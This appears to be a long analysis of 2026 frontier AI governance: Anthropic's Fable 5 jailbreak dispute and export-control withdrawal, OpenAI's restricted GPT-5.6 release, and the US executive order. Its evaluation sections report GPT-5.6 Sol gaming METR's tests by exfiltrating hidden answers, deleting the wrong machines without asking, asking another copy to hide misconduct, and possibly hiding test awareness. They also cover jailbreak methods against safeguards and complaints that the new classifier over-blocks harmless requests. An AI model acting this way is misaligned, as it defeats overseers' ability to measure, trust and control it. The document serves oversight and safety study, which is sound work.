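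Amodei calls the training delay "very substantial" given how close the leading companies are. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would invite a whistleblower. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) considers Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

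### A company that amends its own rules

An obvious criticism is that Anthropic writes the rules, decides whether it has met them and can change them. It has issued five versions of the policy in 2026. The executives who decide on releases also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Trust. Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before it had to meet that standard, and redefined its acceleration threshold a week before the date its August assessment covered.

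Anthropic replies that it cannot write fixed rules for a technology it does not yet understand. In one good example, its 2024 revision relaxed a requirement to test every three months because the deadline had forced staff to run frequent tests instead of better ones. The company publicly records every change, shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees and lets staff report breaches anonymously. It will commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year. In 2024 Anthropic also disclosed its own lapses, including tests that finished three days late and others that left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's abilities.

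These measures make it harder for Anthropic to break its rules unnoticed, but they do much less to stop it from openly weakening them, as it did in February 2026. Anthropic concedes much of this point in the policy, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough.

So far Anthropic has kept control of the evidence such a third party would need. In late November Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked about the redactions in METR's assessment. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied for the company that it broadly agreed with METR but would not give the committee the unredacted report. White said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and accepted that withholding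 them made METR's work hard to verify. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation at all, and suggests the US Congress obtain the full report by subpoena.

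## Claude Fable 5: tested, released, withdrawn by government order and restored

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, after its own staff, UK AISI and several private groups tried to defeat its safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that led the company to withdraw the model for all users. The government acted because of a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

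| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak of Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models without a licence, and Anthropic switches them off for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce lets Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of US organisations |
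| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

### One model in two forms

In April, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to the partners of Project Glasswing and said it hoped to offer models of that strength to everyone once its safeguards were good enough. By June it had a slightly stronger model and believed the safeguards were ready.

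Anthropic reports in the system card that the new model, without safeguards, wrote working exploits for flaws in part of the Firefox browser in 88.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best public model until then. The test left out some of the browser's defences. UK AISI judged that the new model could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. On a simulated network with basic defences, it reached step 21 of 23, but no model finished.

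Anthropic therefore released the same weights in two forms. The Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking safeguards. Fable 5, released to everyone, has classifiers that pass requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifiers also pass on requests that seem intended to collect Fable's answers to train a rival model (distillation). Anthropic said in its launch announcement that requests were passed to Opus 4.8 in less than 5% of sessions.

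This let the public use a stronger model for most work, but anyone who got past the classifiers would reach abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release two months earlier. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes this point in explaining why the government might have had good reason to intervene.

The hacking classifiers work in two stages. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic set the system to block many requests that were probably harmless, and calls these its "safety margin". Some jailbreaks only get the model to answer requests within this margin, which Anthropic would have been willing to answer, while more serious ones get it to help with attacks.

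### The tests before launch

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. Some testers attacked Fable 5 itself, while others mostly attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with very similar protections.

| Tester | Target and effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5, for a little over two days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours, then parts of longer attacks |
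| Gray Swan's public contest | Opus 4.8, about 100,000 attempts | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Gray Swan's private contest | Fable 5, 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8, including five days adapting an earlier jailbreak | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8, about 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreak |
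| ALICE | Opus 4.8 | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no completed task |
| An unnamed partner | Fable 5, with 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5, up to 400 turns a task | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

None of the 2,000 submissions to the private contest succeeded. If the submissions were independent, that would put a 95% upper bound of about 0.15% on the success rate of similar attempts. Contestants could not automate their attacks or rewind the conversation after a block, so the bound does not cover attacks that use those methods. UK AISI used both automated and manual methods, and needed only a few hours to get answers about finding and exploiting software flaws.

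UK AISI warned against treating that time as a measure of the safeguards' strength, because it had little time to test and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. It was still modifying its attack when Anthropic released the model, and thought the changes might let it complete whole tasks. Releasing Fable 5 at that point was the weakest part of Anthropic's decision, because the company would have learned whether the attack worked after a short delay.

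Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published after the order, said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This was true of long tasks, in which the model carries out an attack itself, but UK AISI's method already worked on single questions in more than one area of hacking. Anthropic had been more candid in its launch announcement, which disclosed that UK AISI had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

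Anthropic says the US government also helped to test the safeguards, but the system card attributes no safeguard results to the government. It is also unclear what officials had agreed to. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the government explicitly approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that Anthropic had announced its plans several times and the government had not objected. No law required the government's approval, so officials may not have seen their silence as approval.

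### Amazon's report and the order of 12 June

Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models.

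Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which draws on Politico's reporting. Digital Today reports that there were three calls involving about six senior officials, that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings, and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was limited to one method and not a serious threat, but Bessent told him, "You're making the wrong decision."

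At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, and made no exception for Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

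According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, who had stepped down as White House AI czar in March, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, though the company had seen a report it believed was the basis for the order. These accounts are compatible, since officials may have thought they had described an obvious danger while Anthropic was waiting for technical evidence of one.

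### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic tried the same tasks on eight other models to find out whether Fable 5 had given Amazon's researchers anything unusual. The eight were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The models that could identify the same vulnerabilities included Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. All eight could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

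This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. It doesn't show that the same method couldn't have produced something worse, because Fable 5 has much more hacking ability to unlock than the models in the comparison. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed only routine defensive work within the safety margin. Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", a much more serious claim, and officials offered no public evidence for it.

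Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. In July he told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, according to S&P Global (2026).

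That answer is awkward for the government, because Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own evaluators thought highly of safeguards that Commerce considered inadequate. But strong safeguards can still have a gap, and Anthropic benefits from this account of CAISI's opinion. The Center for AI Safety notes that officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders could not check Anthropic's account against them.

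### Scoring a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government also had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and had published an early version by 4 July, when *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures and add up the scores to get a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). They can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they cannot lower it.

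The Amazon report shows how the scale would work. Assessors would start with capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the score is zero, because attackers could have got the same results from other models. Under the draft rules in Anthropic's proposal, a zero here ends the scoring and puts the jailbreak at level 0.

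If instead the officials were right and the jailbreak did give attackers something new, assessors would then consider its breadth, meaning the number of different targets or tasks it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero for breadth. Amazon's researchers found several vulnerabilities, so the score might be a little higher, but they did not demonstrate a wide range of attacks.

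Ease of weaponisation depends on how much effort and prompting skill someone who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack. Anthropic described the method as simple, which would raise the score, but Amazon's researchers got exploit code in only one case, which would lower it. Discoverability depends on how easily attackers could obtain the technique. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero, while one so easy to find that it is effectively public gets the maximum score. Amazon took its finding to officials, not the public, but other people could probably discover a simple method.

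The result therefore depends mainly on capability gain, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about. A shared scale would have narrowed their argument to a question they could test, though it would not have settled the argument.

Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero now because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is sensible, but it makes a jailbreak of one company's model look less serious when a rival releases a similar model with weak safeguards. OpenAI's policy of considering rivals' models when it sets its own safeguards has the same weakness.

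A jailbreak's score can also reflect how hard its discoverer tried. Someone who uses a jailbreak on an easy flaw and stops will report little capability gain, even if the method would work on much harder ones. UK AISI extended its own jailbreak from single questions to parts of longer attacks in about two days. Assessors should try to extend a jailbreak in a similar way before scoring it zero.

### The new classifier and the return

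Lutnick first eased the controls on 26 June. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

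The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline. That makes sense if Commerce was mainly worried about who could use the model, because it had approved every organisation on the list.

On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The company still limited Mythos 5 to approved organisations while it discussed wider access with the government. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, but did not say what test the model had passed.

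The main change Anthropic described was a new classifier, which it trained while working closely with the government. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that still get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure does not indicate how well Fable 5 would withstand other techniques.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days, some users complained that the model was blocking basic biology questions and restricting coding tasks. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it uses the same safeguards as for Fable 5 but now permits some work on vulnerabilities in source code. That is close to what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do,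 which suggests that Anthropic still considered such help low in risk.

### Export controls as a means of recall

American export rules allow Commerce to require a licence for sending certain technology abroad. They also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company at once, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It had often used these letters to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identifies the Anthropic letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

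The order did not bar American citizens from using Fable 5, but Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so it withdrew the model for everyone. The order worked only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the legal authority is plausible but doubts that it covers all remote use. A model's weights fit most easily into the rules as technology, but ordinary users never receive them. Some answers might also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop hacking tools. That would better support restricting particular answers than banning all foreign users.

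Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it has said that potential access to technology doesn't count as receiving it. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exclude compiled software, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer the source code, so the possibility of laborious extraction may not make access an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

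Another problem is that Lutnick cited a provision on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreign nationals from every country. He also did not say which military-intelligence use he had in mind. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said an "is informed" letter did not need such a review. In a letter, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had bypassed the consultation the law requires for controls on emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had held other models to the same standard, and who could decide to restore access.

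The question about other models matters because Jassy had warned about all of them, but Commerce restricted only Anthropic's. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order. These facts don't prove that the government was retaliating, but as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat and the steps needed to remove it.

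The government has good reason to hold a power that works this quickly, because a public consultation lasting months would be useless if someone published a universal jailbreak for a model that can break into well-protected systems. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. It also argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. In July, two House members, one from each party, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

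### What Anthropic promised

When the controls ended, Anthropic made four commitments to the government. It will give designated officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will assign technical staff to help test them before broad release. It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. It will also provide people and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

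Access to the safeguards is particularly useful because the dispute was about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked. But UK AISI had tested the final safeguards before the launch and found weaknesses, and Anthropic released the model anyway. Earlier access will prevent a similar dispute only if the company and the government agree in advance which findings should delay a release. Anthropic did not set a minimum testing period or promise to wait for approval.

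The government has more leverage than those terms suggest. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process in President Trump's June executive order.

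## GPT-5.6: a limited release at the US government's request

Less than two weeks after the order against Fable 5, the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its unreleased model GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed, and released the model to about 20 companies on 26 June 2026 and to everyone on 9 July. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, and most of the testing was on Sol, the strongest.

### The request and the first 20 companies

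The request came from two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, published on 25 June. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A day earlier, Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

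OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that the company knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer or limit the first group to about 20. OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI did not publish the list, and the government did not publish its criteria.

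A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Officials were also still building the testing framework that President Trump had ordered earlier in June. OpenAI's figures support the comparison. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives scores of 73.5% for Sol and 74.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had chosen to limit Mythos Preview to selected partners, and the White House was asking OpenAI for a similar restriction.

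OpenAI complied, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the limit because it saw this as the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a process they could both reuse.

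OpenAI's best argument is about defenders, since those outside the first 20 companies had to keep working with a weaker model. This argument is much stronger against a six-month restriction than a two-week one. Without the restriction, attackers who got past poor safeguards would also have had the model sooner.

### Why OpenAI did not rate Sol as Critical

OpenAI rated all three models High for both hacking and biology under its Preparedness Framework. The Critical level for hacking requires that a model can attack well-protected systems without human help, and OpenAI judged that none of the three could.

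The main test for this level was VulnLMP, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes. OpenAI gave Sol the source code of widely used, well-protected programs, including browsers, and software that let it pursue many lines of investigation at once. Sol worked for days, finding faults in how the programs handled memory, reproducing the crashes and working out their causes. In some cases it gained partial control, such as the ability to read or change memory it should not have been able to reach, but it never combined these into a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the main obstacle was Sol's poor judgement about which crashes deserved more work and which were dead ends.

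OpenAI took that failure as evidence against a Critical rating, and applied the same conclusion to Terra and Luna because they were weaker at hacking. Outside testers found Sol stronger than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, but still limited. In UK AISI's tests, Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. It did not finish a second simulation, which had more defences. The security company Irregular gave Sol 197 challenges in current software and hardware. Sol solved 19, but none of the nine hardest. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws.

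The case for rating Sol below Critical is reasonable, but it depends on what Sol failed to do under the conditions OpenAI tried. OpenAI acknowledges that better prompts, longer runs or different software around the model could draw out more ability, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. By 1 September, OpenAI had rated its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, Critical.

In biology, OpenAI compared the models with its indicative thresholds, and based those for the High level on the scores of human experts.

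| Biology test | Best GPT-5.6 score | Threshold | Level it indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 55.5% | 31% | High |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory protocols | 43.5% | 54% | High |
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | 84.1% | 80% | High |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 48.0% | 36.4% | High |
| Predicting how well altered virus shells will package | 0.529 | 0.600 | Critical |
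| Picking the one protein in five that binds to a target | 7.6% | 30% | Critical |
| Designing DNA that beats a free design tool's | 13.7% | 90% | Critical |

The models passed three of the four High thresholds and none of the Critical ones. Terra's score of 84.1% counts every refusal as a correct answer, so it may overstate what Terra knows. SecureBio also tested a "railfree" version of Sol, without the usual guardrails. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says this version found a way to evade some systems that screen DNA orders, though a criminal would find the method inconvenient.

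### METR's estimate of 11 hours, or 270

METR (2026) published its evaluation on the day the preview began. It had tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR expresses the length as the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a horizon of ten hours might finish such a task in 20 minutes. To estimate the horizon, METR runs the model on many tasks of known length and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

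chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Sol cheated too often for the method to work well. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had in any other public model run with the same software, and METR's estimate depended on how it scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

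| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The figures range from about a day and a half to nearly seven weeks of human work. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

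The range is so wide because METR has few long tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more. If, for simplicity, all 31 took 16 hours and b were 1, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed at 41% of them, or about 13, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours at 94%, or about 29. Scoring 16 attempts differently would be enough to move the estimate from one horizon to the other. The curve is also mostly guesswork at 270 hours, because that is far longer than most of the tasks.

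None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR concluded that none of the numbers was a robust measurement.

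METR still assessed the risk, using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This is a sensible use of the evidence, but the conclusion depends much more on the other scores than on METR's own measurement.

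A precise time horizon would not have settled whether to release Sol either. Time horizon measures how well a model does long software tasks, but the White House was worried about hacking and whether the safeguards would stop people from using Sol for it. OpenAI also had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on its private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change any of METR's conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

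OpenAI thinks Sol's cheating may come from training it to be persistent, so that it keeps pursuing a task by means its users would not allow. For example, a user inside the company told Sol to delete three virtual machines. When Sol could not find them, it deleted three others without asking, and later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. UK AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of its hacking tests of Sol, slightly less than the 15% for GPT-5.5, so how often Sol cheats seems to depend heavily on the test.

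### When a model recognises a test

To cheat as Sol did, a model has to work out how a test is marked. A related problem is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently. It might behave well only because it expects someone to be checking, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability (sandbagging). It might also mistake a real system for a toy one and act carelessly, which could do real damage when a test is connected to the internet. UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Two of these involved Sol with its hacking classifiers disabled.

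Evaluators usually detect evaluation awareness by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without writing so. It was also often wrong about what a test was for. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, it completely misidentified the purpose in about 70% of samples.

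OpenAI looked for a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Sol did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on this measure, and its rates were highest in tests such as impossible coding tasks. The two results are compatible, because a model can think about its grader without concluding that it is in a safety test. But they show that a single percentage means little without knowing how it was measured, and the same applies to comparing Apollo's 16% with the 43% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2.

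UK AISI's results show why unspoken awareness matters more than the spoken kind. Its testers put Sol into the middle of a research project in which sabotage had already begun, to see whether it would carry on. Sol actively did so in about 1% of runs, and it showed awareness of the test in 9%. Suppose that Sol always behaves well when it recognises a test. If the share of runs in which it does so is a, then:

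true rate of sabotage = measured rate ÷ (1 − a)

If Sol recognised 9% of the tests, the true rate would be about 1.1%, which hardly changes the result. If it silently recognised 90% of them, the true rate would be 10%. Nobody has shown that Sol does this, but reading its chain of thought is not enough to rule this out.

Evaluators therefore try to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI uses a method called deployment simulation, which takes real user conversations with GPT-5.5, removes the last answer and has Sol write a new one. Another model then checks the new answers for misconduct. Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and use other programs, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. When OpenAI asked Sol which of two coding session records was real, Sol mistook the simulation for the real one 42% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that Sol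 could not tell them apart.

Metagaming almost disappeared in these simulations, which suggests that they were realistic. The simulations also predicted that Sol would more often take actions its users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw a similar increase when staff used the model. This agreement is the best evidence that the method works. The method is less useful for predicting rare disasters, because past conversations are unlikely to contain them.

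Evaluators also test for sandbagging directly. Apollo gave Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, and Sol's accuracy did not fall. OpenAI uses a model to rate how much any metagaming seems to undermine a test, and suggests treating an affected test much like one whose answers the tested model saw in training. The rating is an interpretation of what Sol wrote, so it cannot establish that Sol would have acted differently without the metagaming.

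All of these checks work better when the chain of thought accurately shows the model's reasoning. UK AISI found that monitors that could read Sol's reasoning caught much more misconduct than those that saw only its actions. But OpenAI found that Sol was better than earlier models at following instructions to alter its reasoning. It succeeded in 1.3% of cases with reasoning about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Both figures are low, but the increase is unwelcome. OpenAI avoids penalising models in training for what they write in their reasoning, because that would teach them to hide it.

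METR was reassured that Sol had misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misconduct. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI had shared included attempts to tell another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR thinks ordinary testing before release cannot show whether a model behaves better or has only become better at hiding its misconduct, and that evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell.

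### Safeguards and the two weeks of preview

OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found barely reduced Sol's hacking ability. With the safeguards' blocking off, Sol solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks using the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, Sol at first solved 10% of the tasks using the jailbreak. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards and the figure fell to zero, but only for that jailbreak.

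Four private groups began testing on 3 June and continued for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before the general release. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours, including some that let Sol complete long attacks. Its testers had seen the exact wording of OpenAI's rules and the reasoning of the program that enforces them, which gave them a large advantage over an ordinary attacker. OpenAI worked to fix each jailbreak UK AISI reported, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

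OpenAI's two system cards give some idea of what changed during the preview. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient "for the preview period". In the July card, it judged them sufficient for general release and added that Sol's hacking safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. OpenAI also let users send blocked requests to a weaker model, because the stricter safeguards would stop some legitimate work.

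OpenAI had made no such claim in June, which suggests that it tightened the safeguards in between. But the tenfold figure compares Sol with older models, so it does not measure how much the safeguards changed during the two-week preview. In OpenAI's own test of its monitoring, the system caught 81.6% of dangerous hacking conversations according to the June card and 80.6% according to the July card. Blocking ten times as much activity can also mean blocking many more harmless requests.

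CAISI ran the government's additional tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The July card reports outside evaluations by UK AISI, METR, Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular, but none by CAISI, so the public cannot tell whether CAISI found anything or whether its work led to any of the stricter safeguards.

### A clearance that the White House denied giving

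On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad release of the model. Reuters' *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) attributed the approval to the Commerce Department, citing Axios, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*, also wrote on 8 July that Commerce had approved the release after CAISI's tests. OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that it would release the model on Thursday, and the model came out that day.

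A White House official rejected this account, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said that release decisions were entirely up to the companies and that meetings and tests were voluntary, and cited the June executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

The official was right about the law, and OpenAI could have refused the request, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did. The government had approved the first customers, Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant agency's approval, and Commerce had just forced Anthropic to withdraw a model. Roytburg and Nolan report that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic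 member of the House, objecting that officials were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models.

The restriction probably did little harm, because the preview was short and OpenAI may have improved the safeguards during it. The denial is harder to defend. When an agency openly approves a release, people can ask it what it tested and why the results were good enough. With GPT-5.6, the government influenced who got the model and when, but no official took responsibility for judging that it was ready.

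## The US executive order of June 2026 and its unpublished testing framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order started a voluntary process in which developers can let the government examine their strongest models before any other outsider gets them. The White House official cited this process when denying that the government had cleared GPT-5.6. Officials finished the details by 1 August but did not publish them, so most of what outsiders know comes from the order's text and people who attended private meetings.

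### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of the order is about defending computer systems against attackers who use AI, but Section 3 is about new models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave three departments 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury, the Defense Department acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department has only an advisory role, through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, although it was already testing models for the government.

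Clause (a) requires officials to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide how strong a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director determines whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

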